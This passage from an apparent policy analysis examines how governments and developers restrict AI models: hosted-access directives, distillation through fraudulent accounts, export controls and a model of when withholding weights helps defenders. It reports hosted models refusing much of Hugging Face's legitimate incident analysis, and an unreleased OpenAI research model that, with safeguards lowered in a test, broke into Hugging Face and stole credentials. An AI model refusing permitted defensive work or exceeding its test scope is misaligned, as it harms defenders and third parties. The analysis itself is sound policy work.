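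Graylin and Rosenwasser also argue that a ban on foreign nationals would keep most engineers at American AI companies from using their companies' models, since up to 70 percent of the technical staff at the leading companies are foreign-born. This overstates the problem, because many foreign-born engineers are citizens or permanent residents, whom the directive didn't cover. The directive would still have been a serious problem for the rest.

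It's too early to say whether customers left American models permanently. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models went from less than 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 percent of traffic among the top models in 2026. But they published that figure less than three weeks after the directive, so most of the growth must have come earlier, probably because the Chinese models were cheap and good. Measuring the directive's effect would require comparing customers who lost Fable with similar customers who had never used it.

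The next intervention may also take a different form, with the company and the government agreeing in advance on who gets a model. OpenAI reportedly accepted government approval rights over certain customers, according to National Law Review. Such an agreement means the company doesn't have to turn off anyone's service, but the government may then refuse customers without the public knowing.

### Copying a model through its answers

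In distillation, a developer sends questions or tasks to a stronger model, collects the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. The developer can also have the stronger model grade the new model's attempts, and use the grades in training. This can be cheaper than paying experts to write examples, and it doesn't require access to the stronger model's weights.

Developers routinely distill their own models, training smaller and cheaper ones on the outputs of larger ones. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model when the competitor forbids it. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. These are Anthropic's own counts,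 and it competes with all three companies.

The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer might get through in a few weeks. Anthropic did not sell access in China, a restriction similar to the nationality rule that Commerce later tried to impose, but the accounts still gained access. A government that tells a company to exclude foreigners should expect determined ones to get around the rule.

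We can't tell from the number of exchanges how much the copying helped. If each of Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges produced 2,000 tokens, the total would be 6.8 billion, less than a thousandth of the text developers use to train a large model. But a few good examples late in training can matter more than a huge amount of ordinary text.

For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande and colleagues trained weaker models on ChatGPT's answers. The models learned to sound like ChatGPT and pleased human judges, but they hardly improved on tasks that those answers didn't cover.

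DeepSeek got much better results in January 2025, when it trained small models on about 800,000 examples produced with its R1 model. One with 32 billion weights solved 72.6 percent of the problems from an American mathematics competition, while a model of the same size that learned by trial and error solved 47 percent.

The results are consistent with each other if distillation mostly trains a capable model to use knowledge it already has. DeepSeek started from better models than Gudibande and his colleagues had, and it had R1's full written reasoning to copy. American companies usually show customers only a summary of the reasoning, so each answer gives a copier less to train on. DeepSeek's experiment also provides little evidence of how much distillation can improve a model that is already near the frontier. Anthropic attributed 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, less than a fifth of the number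 of examples in that experiment.

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers would be about seven months further behind if they couldn't follow American ones. Distillation alone probably saves them at most that much time, because the estimate also includes other ways of following, such as reading published research and seeing which ideas work.

Anthropic responded in February with software to detect suspicious patterns of use, and shared warning signs with other AI companies. It also tightened identity checks for the types of accounts that copiers had abused most often, such as those for education, security research and startups. Some of these measures burden honest users. Researchers who test a model for dangerous abilities also send thousands of similar questions, so their use can look suspicious, and a student may not have the documents a company wants to see. Hiding a model's reasoning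 makes copying harder, but customers then have more trouble understanding its mistakes.

Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* reports that some US officials suggested restricting Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation. This might deter future distillation, but it wouldn't remove any capabilities from models that people have already downloaded.

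Preventing the distillation of dangerous capabilities matters because the copier may publish the resulting model. If Moonshot uses Claude's outputs to teach its own model a hacking technique and then releases that model's weights, everyone gets the technique without Claude's safeguards. Preventing the copying would delay everyone who would have used those weights. But anyone can distil an open-weight model on their own machines, where its developer can't detect the requests.

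### Chokepoints after release

Khawam argued in September 2026 that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models after developers lose control of the weights, but only if they target the right chokepoints, and few possible ones remain.

Most people who want to use a very large open model don't have the 64 AI chips needed to run it, so they have to go through a company that hosts it, and that company can monitor them or cut them off. Lawfare reports that some in Washington want to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Stout would also make the companies that provide access responsible for preventing misuse, and wants the government to abandon export controls that don't work.

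Export law may be the wrong tool for regulating companies that host open models. The exclusion for published material covers the models' weights, and giving a customer access to a hosted model may not count as an export. American companies already can't knowingly support foreign programmes to build weapons of mass destruction, even with technology that needs no licence. But that rule applies only if the hosting company knows what its customer is doing, and it doesn't cover an ordinary criminal gang attacking hospitals. A law requiring hosts to check their customers would address the problem more directly, and could cover American customers as well as foreign ones.

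Such a law would still be weaker than the order against Fable. Anthropic alone could switch off Fable, while any company with enough chips can host Kimi K3. If American hosts start asking customers for passports, a gang can move to a host in a country that doesn't require them. The gang would lose some time finding one, and perhaps some money if the new host was a fraud. A sophisticated attacker would avoid the law by running the model on private machines.

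The delay would also shrink as small models improve. If an ability reaches open weights four months after it first appears, and home computers a year after it first appears, controls on hosting companies can limit its use for about eight months. Controls on chips can also help, but only against people who need a lot of them.

Just before publication is a much better time to intervene, because if a developer holds back a model's weights, everyone without a substitute has to wait. For American models, this would mean narrowing the exclusion for published weights. Beijing would decide for Chinese models, and its commerce ministry has reportedly talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limits on sending weights overseas, according to Trivium China Podcast's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments*.

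So a modest version of Khawam's claim holds up. If hosts in enough countries cooperate, controls after release can make a large open model harder for opportunistic attackers to use for a while.

The table compares the controls. The delays are rough estimates, except for the 19 days. The ones based on the open-weight lag assume that dangerous abilities spread about as fast as general ones.

| Object of control | Who has to wait | For how long | Cost to lawful users |
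|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer of closed weights (4E091, never enforced) | Foreign companies and governments that would obtain the weights legally; thieves only if security improves too | About four months, if the control ends when an open model catches up | Customers outside allied countries can't run the best closed models on their own machines |
| Publication of weights (no American control) | Everyone without a substitute, including most opportunistic attackers | Until another developer publishes a similar model, perhaps a few months | Researchers, startups and hospitals lose a model they could run privately |
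| Hosted access (the June 2026 directive) | All users of the model, American or foreign; attackers only if other models aren't good enough | 19 days for Fable 5 | Customers worldwide lose a service without warning, and may trust the provider less afterwards |
| Distillation | Developers that copy, and anyone waiting for them to publish | Unknown; probably less than seven months | Identity checks, wrongly closed accounts and less visible reasoning |
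| Hosting of open models | Opportunistic attackers who can't run a large model themselves | Up to about eight months, less if foreign hosts don't cooperate | Identity checks, less privacy and perhaps fewer hosts |

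## Whether withholding a model delays attackers or defenders

Withholding a model's weights may delay a hospital's security staff more than a foreign intelligence agency, which might steal the weights or build a similar model. Commey, who proposed measuring how long real attackers take to get a substitute, also calculates when withholding does more harm than good. The inputs are illustrative guesses, so the results help identify which facts matter most but aren't a basis for deciding whether to withhold a model.

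### Four policies and three groups

Commey imagines a developer that has already trained a model useful for both attack and defence. The developer can choose among four policies:

1. Controlled access: the developer keeps the weights and offers hosted access.
2. A defender-first window: selected defenders get the model early, and everyone can download it after a set period.
3. Safeguarded open weights: the developer publishes the weights immediately, after training the model to refuse harmful requests.
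4. Minimally restricted open weights: the developer publishes the weights immediately, with few safeguards.

If a developer withholds a model, sophisticated attackers can look for substitutes, and so can defenders, who include companies, hospitals and volunteer programmers. Opportunistic attackers mostly wait for tools that are cheap and easy to use.

Commey assumes that a group's chance of finding a substitute in the next month does not depend on how long it has already looked. The wait then follows an exponential distribution, and a group with a rate of λ a year waits 1/λ years on average. The rates for different routes add up. For example, theft at 0.4 a year and a rival's release at 0.55 would give 0.95, which is Commey's total for sophisticated attackers. They therefore wait 1.05 years on average, while defenders, with a rate of 0.70, wait 1.43 years.

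### What each side loses by waiting

To compare these waits, Commey discounts later access at a rate, ρ, of 0.35 a year. A group that finds a substitute after T years and keeps it has e^(−ρT)/ρ discounted years of access. With an exponential wait, the average of e^(−ρT) is λ/(λ + ρ), so the group's average access, A, is:

A = λ / [ρ(λ + ρ)]

A rises with λ, so under controlled access, sophisticated attackers have more access than defenders exactly when the attackers find substitutes faster. With Commey's numbers, attackers get 2.09 discounted years of access and defenders get 1.90. The attackers' advantage of about 0.18 years is worth roughly two months of access today.

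Withholding still leaves attackers with less access than open release would. If the developer published the weights on the first day, attackers and defenders would each have 1/ρ, or 2.86, discounted years of access. Withholding reduces attackers' access by 0.77 of those years and defenders' by 0.95. If nothing else mattered, withholding would be the better choice whenever a year of attackers' access does more than about 1.24 times as much damage as a year of defenders' access prevents.

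Commey also asks what publication adds by a particular date. After one year of withholding, attackers have a 61 percent chance of having found a substitute, and defenders have a 50 percent chance. Publication would raise both to 100 percent, adding 39 percentage points for attackers and 50 for defenders. But a model can be much more useful to one side. In one of Commey's examples, attackers find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, yet publication still helps attackers more because the model is five times as useful to them as it is to defenders.

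A state that already has an equally good model loses nothing when a developer withholds another. In that case, withholding is justified only if stopping other attackers or avoiding the risk of a permanent loss outweighs what defenders lose without the model.

### Attackers who have no substitute

The comparison can reverse for opportunistic attackers, who have almost no other way to get the capability. Their λ is close to zero, so withholding the model denies them nearly all of the 2.86 years.

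Suppose that each year of access lets sophisticated attackers do as much damage as defenders prevent. Publishing is then better than withholding by 0.18 years' worth of prevented damage. But if opportunistic attackers together do just 7 percent as much damage per year, their access adds 0.20 years' worth of damage, and withholding is better. This simple sum leaves out the everyday benefits of openness and the extra protection from having more defenders, which Commey's full calculation includes.

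Safeguards can reduce this misuse even though people can remove them. Commey assumes that they deter 62 percent of opportunistic misuse and make defenders' use of the model 13 percent less effective, and that sophisticated attackers remove them. The deterrence figure may be too high, because people often post versions of models without safeguards, which opportunistic attackers can use without knowing how to remove the safeguards themselves.

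### Giving defenders a head start

A defender-first window tries to give useful access to defenders without giving it to opportunistic attackers at the same time. But early access protects nobody until the defenders have used it, for example by finding a flaw, repairing it and installing the repair. Suppose they finish this work at a rate of μ a year and the window lasts τ years. The chance that they finish before attackers find a substitute and before the public release is:

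P = [μ/(μ + λ)] × [1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)]

Here λ is the sophisticated attackers' rate. The first factor is the chance that defenders would beat the attackers if there were no deadline, and the second is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes.

If defenders take just under five months on average (μ = 2.5) and attackers take just over a year (λ = 0.95), a one-year window succeeds about 70 percent of the time. If defenders instead take two years on average (μ = 0.5) and attackers take three months (λ = 4), it succeeds only 11 percent of the time. Extending the window indefinitely would barely help, because the first factor limits the chance of success to one in nine.

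Attackers may already be faster than Commey's rate of 0.95 per year. Open-weight models have recently matched closed ones within months, and an attacker who needed four months on average would have a rate of 3 per year. A one-year window would then succeed only about 45 percent of the time, even with fast defenders.

An open release from a rival also gives attackers and defenders a substitute on the same day, whereas Commey assumes that their waits are independent. The advantage then depends on who can use the model first. Commey partly addresses this in an extension that allows for a delay between publication and use. In that extension, immediate safeguarded release beats the window only if defenders put the model to use sooner than sophisticated attackers do, with the other inputs at their starting values.

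A single rate for all defenders also obscures large differences between them. A window like the one in Project Glasswing could work for Mozilla, which employs people to repair its code, but fail for overloaded volunteers.

### Which policy comes out best

Commey's full calculation also counts privacy, competition and other everyday benefits, and subtracts a one-off penalty from open release because nobody can recall the weights. With the starting values, a defender-first window of 1.72 years scores best, at −1.07. Safeguarded open weights are close behind at −1.11, followed by controlled access at −1.46 and minimally restricted weights at −1.96. The units are arbitrary, so only the comparison matters. Commey also warns against treating 1.72 years as a recommendation, partly because the calculation didn't allow windows longer than two years.

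Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs, spread across ranges around the starting values. Safeguarded open weights came out best in 43.6 percent of them, the defender-first window in 31.3 percent, controlled access in 18.3 percent and minimally restricted weights in 6.8 percent.

These percentages can't be read as the chances that each policy is right, because the combinations may not be equally likely in the real world. Commey chose the ranges to illustrate the competing arguments and didn't estimate them from data. Controlled access wins 7.7 percent of the time with narrower ranges and 32.3 percent with wider ones, where it wins almost as often as safeguarded open weights, at 33.4 percent.

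Controlled access does better when there is more opportunistic misuse, winning 2.5 percent of the combinations in the quarter of the range with the least misuse and 38.2 percent in the quarter with the most. Faster sophisticated attackers have a smaller effect in the other direction, reducing its share from 25.3 to 12.9 percent. Controlled access wins 6.5 percent of the time when open release brings large everyday benefits and 31.5 percent when those benefits are small. All 2,048 combinations assume that open release brings more everyday benefit than controlled access, which tilts the results towards openness.

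Someone could therefore accept Commey's result about access and still favour withholding because of opportunistic attackers. To choose between policies, a developer would need to know how long each group takes to get a substitute, how quickly defenders turn access into protection, and how often safeguards block their work. Commey says nobody has measured any of these, though some events of 2026 provide evidence about the last two.

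### When safeguards stopped the defenders

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face began during an internal security test at OpenAI, according to OpenAI (2026). OpenAI had reduced its models' safeguards for the test, and its investigation found that the main attacker was a research model it had never released. The models uploaded a malicious dataset that made one of Hugging Face's computers run their code. They then stole passwords and other credentials and moved through several of Hugging Face's internal systems over a weekend.

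Hugging Face's staff tried to use hosted models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but they had to submit real attack commands, and the safeguards couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers. Fortune (2026) reports that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and that they "refused a large part of that work". Hugging Face says its staff used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 instead and finished in hours what would usually take days.

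This is good evidence that a restriction can delay defenders without affecting the attacker. However, the obstacle was the safeguards on hosted models, not the withholding of weights. The accounts that Commey reviewed don't show how often the models refused or whether another model would have worked as well as GLM-5.2. Hugging Face is also an unusual victim, since its business is AI. A small hospital with access to the same weights might have nobody who could set up the model during an attack.

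Hugging Face says the episode is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, but it advises defenders to test a model they can run themselves before they need it. Commey points out that such a model doesn't have to be public. A developer could give vetted organisations a private copy, or let identified responders use a hosted model with fewer safeguards during an emergency. Either would have helped Hugging Face without giving opportunistic attackers anything, but in July the open model was the one available.

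### Gold Eagle and the work of repair

The US government's main attempt to speed up defenders is Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws. The White House (2026) launched it on 14 July, as a June executive order required. AI companies, utilities, banks and others can report flaws. Engineers from government and industry check the reports, decide which are most urgent and help with repairs. A White House official quoted in Hadas Gold's *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (2026) said one aim was to stop people wasting resources on the same flaws.

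Duplicate work is a problem. In May, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called the private mailing list for reporting security flaws in its core "almost entirely unmanageable", because researchers were using the same AI tools and finding the same flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* says that the number of security reports and enquiries sent to the team behind OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, rose from about nine a month to roughly 70.

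Gold Eagle's early results were modest. CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* reports that it was already receiving information about flaws and deciding which repairs were most urgent when it launched. But the announcement gave no figures for repair times or prevented attacks. In Commey's terms, Gold Eagle is meant to raise μ and reach more defenders, and the number of reports it receives wouldn't show whether it does either. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) describes it as coordinating repairs without ordering them, so companies remain free to ignore it.

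The security expert Alex Stamos objects to giving the Treasury a leading role. He told Cybersecurity Dive that Congress had already assigned this work to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, and that the government should restore CISA's staff and its relationships with companies. CISA says it is helping to run Gold Eagle.

The clearinghouse can also speed up only part of the process. In October, Microsoft released fixes for more than 1,400 flaws at once, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). September's batch of nearly 1,000 was already about ten times the usual size. Microsoft attributes the increase to AI tools that find flaws, but its customers still have to test and install the fixes. Good advice about which fixes to install first could help them a great deal. Microsoft fixed more than 4,000 flaws in the first ten months of 2026, while CISA added only 26 Microsoft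 flaws to its list of those that attackers are known to exploit.

Many organisations are slow to install fixes. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reports that in a survey by ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, 45 percent of companies that manage other organisations' IT took more than three months to apply critical fixes to critical systems. If those waits were exponentially distributed, the average would be just under four months. Attackers can sometimes exploit a newly announced flaw within days or even minutes. If they took a week on average, a typical company would install the fix first only about 6 percent of the time. Once a flaw has been announced, which side acts first no longer depends on who has the most advanced model.

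Slow installation also gives attackers time to study the published fix. In mid-October, developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, fixed a serious flaw that a researcher at Anthropic had reported. Anthropic said Claude had written a working attack that exploited it. Hackaday found that two major versions of Linux, Ubuntu and Red Hat, were still listed as vulnerable on 31 October. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins had counted about 2.1 million servers reachable through the affected feature, and someone already seemed to be searching for them.

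### Two months to prepare for an attack on PHP

Defenders had a longer head start with two flaws in PHP, a programming language that up to 70 percent of websites use. A researcher using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found one of the flaws, and the security company Wiz independently found both. MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Critical PHP Flaws* reports that OpenAI then helped coordinate two months of work with PHP's maintainers, security companies and government agencies. The participants shared information about the flaws rather than access to a model, but they were also trying to protect systems before attackers caught up.

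The maintainers sent fixes to Linux distributors before releasing them on 21 October. They also wrote emergency fixes for old versions they no longer officially support, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA, CISA Urge Immediate Patching of PHP2Shell Flaws*.

But the secret leaked a day early. The chief executive of Cloudflare, which protects websites from attacks, said the company saw thousands of attempts to exploit the flaws in the hours before the public announcement. ITPro's *CISA urges federal agencies to patch after PHP exploits observed* quotes him as saying the number reached hundreds of thousands within two hours of the announcement and later millions.

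Most of these attempts seem to have failed. By 23 October CrowdStrike had seen no successful attack, partly, it said, because attackers had to adapt each attack to the website's version of PHP and other software (MeriTalk's *CISA Sets Oct. 29 Deadline for Federal Agencies*). On 27 October, however, *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws* (Jones, 2026) reported that some attacks had worked. Three days later, Hackaday reported that researchers were still struggling to demonstrate a complete attack, so the extent of the damage was unclear.

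The two months gave the maintainers time to write and test the repair, but most website owners could not start installing it until 21 October. Those who were slow to install it had to rely on the attack being difficult. Telling more owners earlier would have given them more time but increased the risk of a leak. Commey's formula leaves out leaks by the chosen recipients, so it is probably too optimistic about windows that include many people.

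### Why biology is different

Installing a software fix can take months, but making another copy of it costs almost nothing. A model might help design a vaccine, but people would still have to test it, manufacture it and give it to millions of patients. If a biological defence takes five years on average and sophisticated attackers have Commey's rate of 0.95, a one-year window has only a 12 percent chance of success.

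Stockpiling masks, improving ventilation and screening DNA orders don't require a frontier model, so the slowness of these defences is not a reason to publish one. Researchers who need the model's most dangerous abilities could use hosted access, if safeguards didn't block their work. Commey's worry about delaying defenders therefore applies much less to biology than to hacking, and a single biological attacker could do much more harm than a single hacker.

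The case for withholding still depends on how many opportunistic attackers a model would help. In a randomised trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues asked 153 novices to carry out laboratory work resembling the steps needed to make a virus. Some could use AI models from mid-2025, and the others had only the internet. About four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the core work, compared with about five in the internet group (6.6 percent). The models clearly didn't turn most novices into competent virologists, so high scores on written virology tests can overstate how much a model helps a beginner in the laboratory.

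The trial was too small to rule out a worrying effect. With so few successes, the results are compatible with AI lowering the completion rate by about 9 percentage points or raising it by about 6, nearly doubling it. Researchers would need about 1,000 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 10 percent. Even a rise of that size matters, because one success could start a pandemic.

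The trial tested only novices, so it doesn't show how much AI helps trained biologists, who would be more likely to succeed. Models have also improved a great deal since mid-2025. The results give some reassurance about publishing a model no better than the ones in the trial, but a developer would need a new trial before releasing the weights of a much stronger one.

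## Whether the United States and China have struck a bargain

If an American company withholds a dangerous model, it delays opportunistic attackers only until someone publishes a similar one, and at the moment that would probably be a Chinese company. Both governments have some power over what their developers publish, yet neither is known to have forbidden a release. They may be keeping a tacit bargain, but each may also just be pursuing its own interests, or be divided over what those interests are.

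### What Washington promotes and what it threatens

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 left the decision to publish a model to its developer, but said the government should create a supportive environment for open models. Its strategic reason was that open models could become the standard in some businesses and in academic research around the world, and the administration wanted those models to be American.

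A year later the White House left open models out of a safety measure. On 4 August 2026 it showed leading AI companies a framework for testing models before release. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), an article by China's state news agency Xinhua, cites American reports that companies would voluntarily submit closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities. American open-weight models would be exempt, at least until they became much more capable. The White House did not plan to publish the framework, so outsiders know about it only through unnamed people. If they described it correctly, it exempts the one kind of release that nobody can undo, which is odd for a safety measure. Officials may have thought that the best open models were Chinese and that American ones added little risk.

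Washington has threatened the Chinese developers but taken little action against them. After Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July, Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, accused the company of large-scale, covert distillation. Treasury Secretary Bessent threatened sanctions and placement on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which makes it hard for American companies to supply the foreign firms on it. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) wrote that some listings seemed certain. In November, Reuters reported in Hindustan Times that American officials had still not restricted or punished Chinese AI companies over their models.

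The United States has taken smaller measures. In June the Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu to its list of companies that it says support the Chinese military. Congress has ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems. Sharma (2026) observes in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that every restriction Congress has enacted on Chinese models works through government purchases, so private companies remain free to use the models.

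According to the same Reuters report, the Treasury and the science office have discussed requiring companies that use Chinese models to say so on their websites. Airbnb, for example, uses Alibaba's Qwen in its customer service agent. Three people told Reuters that officials wanted to discourage reliance on Chinese AI without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It wasn't clear whether the idea had much support. One of the government's own websites had also used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

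### Chinese open models as influence

Beijing promotes open models partly because they win it friends and customers abroad. Sharma, a law professor, compares this with the way China sold telephone networks. Chinese state credit let countries such as Ethiopia buy equipment from Huawei and ZTE that they could not otherwise afford, and those countries then found it hard to switch suppliers. Even the United States has struggled to replace Chinese equipment. Congress set aside $1.9 billion to remove it from rural networks, then had to find another $3 billion, and the work is unfinished.

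Sharma accepts that model weights are different, because China can't switch off a downloaded copy. She thinks dependence will come from a country's need for the next model and from the chips, cloud services and trained engineers around the current one. In 2025 Malaysia announced a "sovereign AI" that was a DeepSeek model running on Huawei chips, but the government retracted the announcement within a day, under American pressure. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 also requires large hosting companies to negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot.

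Dependence on Chinese systems is limited for now, because a ministry could retrain on an American model within a few months. It would grow if engineers built tools and modified models around Chinese systems faster than they could move them to other systems.

The American Action Plan makes nearly the same argument, with the countries reversed. Each government wants the world to build on its country's open models, so each has a reason to tolerate their publication whatever the other does.

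### Announcement No. 48

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports. Of the 23 that concern AI, six would be banned from export and 17 would need a licence, according to Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026). The bans would cover tools that write and disguise malicious code for attacks on critical systems. Tools that help people find software flaws would need a licence, presumably because defenders use them too.

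A licence would also be necessary to export the core technology of a large model, including its weights and source code, if the model met any one of three tests:

- Its training took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters, which here means weights.
- It ranks in the world's top ten on certain public evaluations at the time of export.

ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that no released Chinese model is thought to have reached the computing threshold. The largest used about a fifth of that computing power. Four Chinese models, including Kimi K3, exceed 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek's and Z.ai's models were below that size in October, but their next ones might not be. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that Alibaba is planning models with 5 to 10 trillion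 parameters.

A developer could avoid the parameter test by building a model with 1.9 trillion parameters. The ranking test would be harder to avoid, because the ministries don't say whose rankings count, and a model could qualify through its popularity or training efficiency as well as its general ability. None of the tests measures how dangerous a model is. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) describes no AI entry that concerns help with biological weapons. A separate entry would ban the export of laboratory methods for making pathogens more dangerous.

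### Would China still allow open releases?

China's proposed export controls on AI technology would mostly still allow open releases, but companies would need permission for new ones. ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) reproduces the commerce ministry's explanation. The controls would not cover technology that is already public, for example because a developer has published it. A new open release would qualify for automatic licensing, so in most cases it could go ahead as soon as the company filed the paperwork.

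National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) confirms that a first release does not count as already public. The published weights of Kimi K3 would therefore remain free to share, but Moonshot would need a licence to publish a successor of the same size. The ministries haven't yet defined the procedure or who qualifies. Technologies on the prohibited list, including models trained on what China calls "core data" and used to provide services, would not get an automatic licence.

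Even an automatic licence would add a legal step at which Beijing could block publication, and Washington has no such step. Officials could also make a company use the ordinary procedure instead, and then delay or refuse the licence. They could take up to 30 working days to approve negotiations and another 15 to decide on the licence, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026). The total is about nine weeks, roughly half the recent average open-weight lag.

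A company could run a restricted model in China and sell foreigners access through an API, app or website without a licence, because the ministry bases its decision on whether the technology itself moves abroad. The company would need a licence to install the model on a foreign customer's computers, except for lightweight versions on the user's own device. If the developer ran the model on its own cloud abroad, the licence might be automatic.

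One part of the announcement took effect immediately. Since 16 October, companies have had to register before selling a listed technology abroad, licensing it for foreign use or transferring control of it to a foreigner. Registration does not require approval. A social media account run by China's state broadcaster said on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases and foreign licensing, according to ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. The broadcaster has an interest in making the rule look easy to follow, but the releases at least show that registration does not amount to a ban.

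The controls were still a draft on 3 December, when Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer described them. Earlier revisions give a rough idea of how long they might take to become final. *因时而变* (段, 鲁 and colleagues, 2024) recounts how a draft from late 2022 became final in December 2023, after the ministry had narrowed some entries in response to industry comments. Another draft was published on 2 January 2025, and Xinhua's *China revises catalog of technologies subject to export controls* (2025) reports that it became final on 15 July. At those speeds, the AI controls would become final between late April and October 2027. Companies with a large model nearly ready have a reason to publish it before then.

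The two governments are strict about different things, as the table shows.

| Layer | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing weights | No licence needed; government promotes American open models | Government promotes openness; registration now, automatic licences proposed for the largest models |
| Hosted access for foreigners | Restricted for two models in June 2026 | Outside the proposed controls on large models |
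| AI hacking tools | Voluntary tests of leading closed models | Export ban or licence proposed |
| Chips | Licences for many exports and large rentals | Government discourages dependence on American chips |

### Two possible bargains

In a bargain over weights, each government would keep its developers from publishing their most dangerous models in return for the other doing the same. In a bargain over trade, Washington would leave Chinese AI developers alone and Beijing would hold off on economic retaliation. The results differ when the two bargains are judged by the five conditions for accepting the spread of a dangerous technology.

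Stopping the spread of open weights would create problems for both governments. Washington would anger the companies that signed July's open letter, and Sharma doubts that a ban on downloading Chinese models would be lawful. Beijing would lose foreign users and some influence. These problems help explain why both governments tolerate open weights, but they would exist even if the two had struck no bargain.

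American startups benefit from cheap Chinese models, and Chinese developers gain foreign users. Neither benefit depends on restraint by the other government. Each country would be safer if the other kept its best hacking models unpublished, but neither government has said that it restrains its own developers in return for this.

There is better evidence for an exchange over trade. The weekly bulletin *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), from the Shenzhen government office 深圳市商务发展促进中心, reported in June that the US Commerce Department had put off adding more than 100 Chinese companies to the Entity List. Washington's reported wish to avoid angering Beijing with rules on Chinese models also fits such an exchange. Washington might hope for steady supplies of rare earths, metals whose processing China dominates, in return.

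**A limit both sides recognise.** China's draft and the American control on closed weights both set a threshold of 10²⁶, which also appears in an earlier American executive order and a California law. The two governments used the number for different purposes, so it doesn't amount to one of Schelling's focal points. The American rule, now abolished, exempted open weights, whereas China would require a licence for open releases above the threshold and would normally grant it. No Chinese model has reached the threshold. A bargain over weights would need a shared idea of which models are too dangerous to publish, and there isn't one. The Entity List provides a much clearer limit for a bargain over trade, because a company is either on it or not.

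Releases of model weights are public, so breaches would be visible, but the reasons for withholding weights are harder to determine. Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship model, and an American official can't easily tell whether it did so to please Beijing, to protect its revenue or to keep a promise to Washington. Trade sanctions, by contrast, are usually public and come with an explanation.

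The closest thing to a test of whether a bargain exists came in July, when Moonshot published Kimi K3. If the two governments had a bargain against publishing such capable models, the release broke it, but Washington had imposed no penalty four months later.

The United States and China respond quickly to each other's trade measures. On 22 June, two weeks after the Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu to its list, China banned exports of goods with military uses to ten American companies. It also barred government bodies from buying the products of 46 American companies, according to CISTEC's *中国における米国企業に対する両用品目の輸出禁止、政府調達禁止* (2026). China's commerce ministry said it was responding to the American list (MOFCOM, 2026). In August, China retaliated again, this time over American restrictions on Chinese drones, telecoms equipment and other goods. CISTEC's *米連邦通信委員会（FCC）等による措置に対する中国の一連の対抗措置* (2026)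 quotes the ministry as saying that those restrictions seriously violated an understanding between the two countries' leaders.

A bargain over weights therefore fails the conditions on the limit and the response, and probably the one on the gain. A truce over trade could meet all five conditions, and open models may benefit from it. But if the ministry is right about the leaders' understanding, that truce would be partly declared rather than tacit. It also wouldn't fully protect Chinese developers, since the American rule of November on renting chips targeted them directly.

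### China's reasons of its own

The Chinese draft can be explained without a bargain. The ministry says the revision is meant to keep attack tools from "non-state actors or malicious entities" (English wording from Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*) and is not aimed at any country. A government would say that whether or not it were true, but other evidence supports the ministry's account.

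By 22 July the ministry had been consulting AI and chip companies about export controls, according to a Financial Times report summarised in TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026). Kratsios and Bessent made their threats about a day later, so the consultations can't have been a response to them, although Kratsios had already accused China in April of stealing American AI on an "industrial scale".

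The draft also covers much that is unrelated to dangerous models, including the sale of Chinese AI startups to foreigners, which it would bring under export control. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a startup that had moved from China to Singapore, and Beijing had the deal reversed. ChinaTalk thinks the new rules would give officials a firmer basis for reversing such deals. *China's dynamic adjustments to its tech export management*, a commentary in the state newspaper Global Times, complains that American investment rules have pushed Chinese startups to move abroad, and cites a video generation company that left Shenzhen for the United States.

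In the same week, the ministry announced controls on equipment such as tunnelling machines and parts for dredging ships. In a later article, ChinaTalk (2026) argues that Beijing is looking for new sources of leverage over many countries, and that the rules on tunnelling machines hit India hardest. Beijing may want to use this leverage in a future bargain, but that doesn't show it has already made one.

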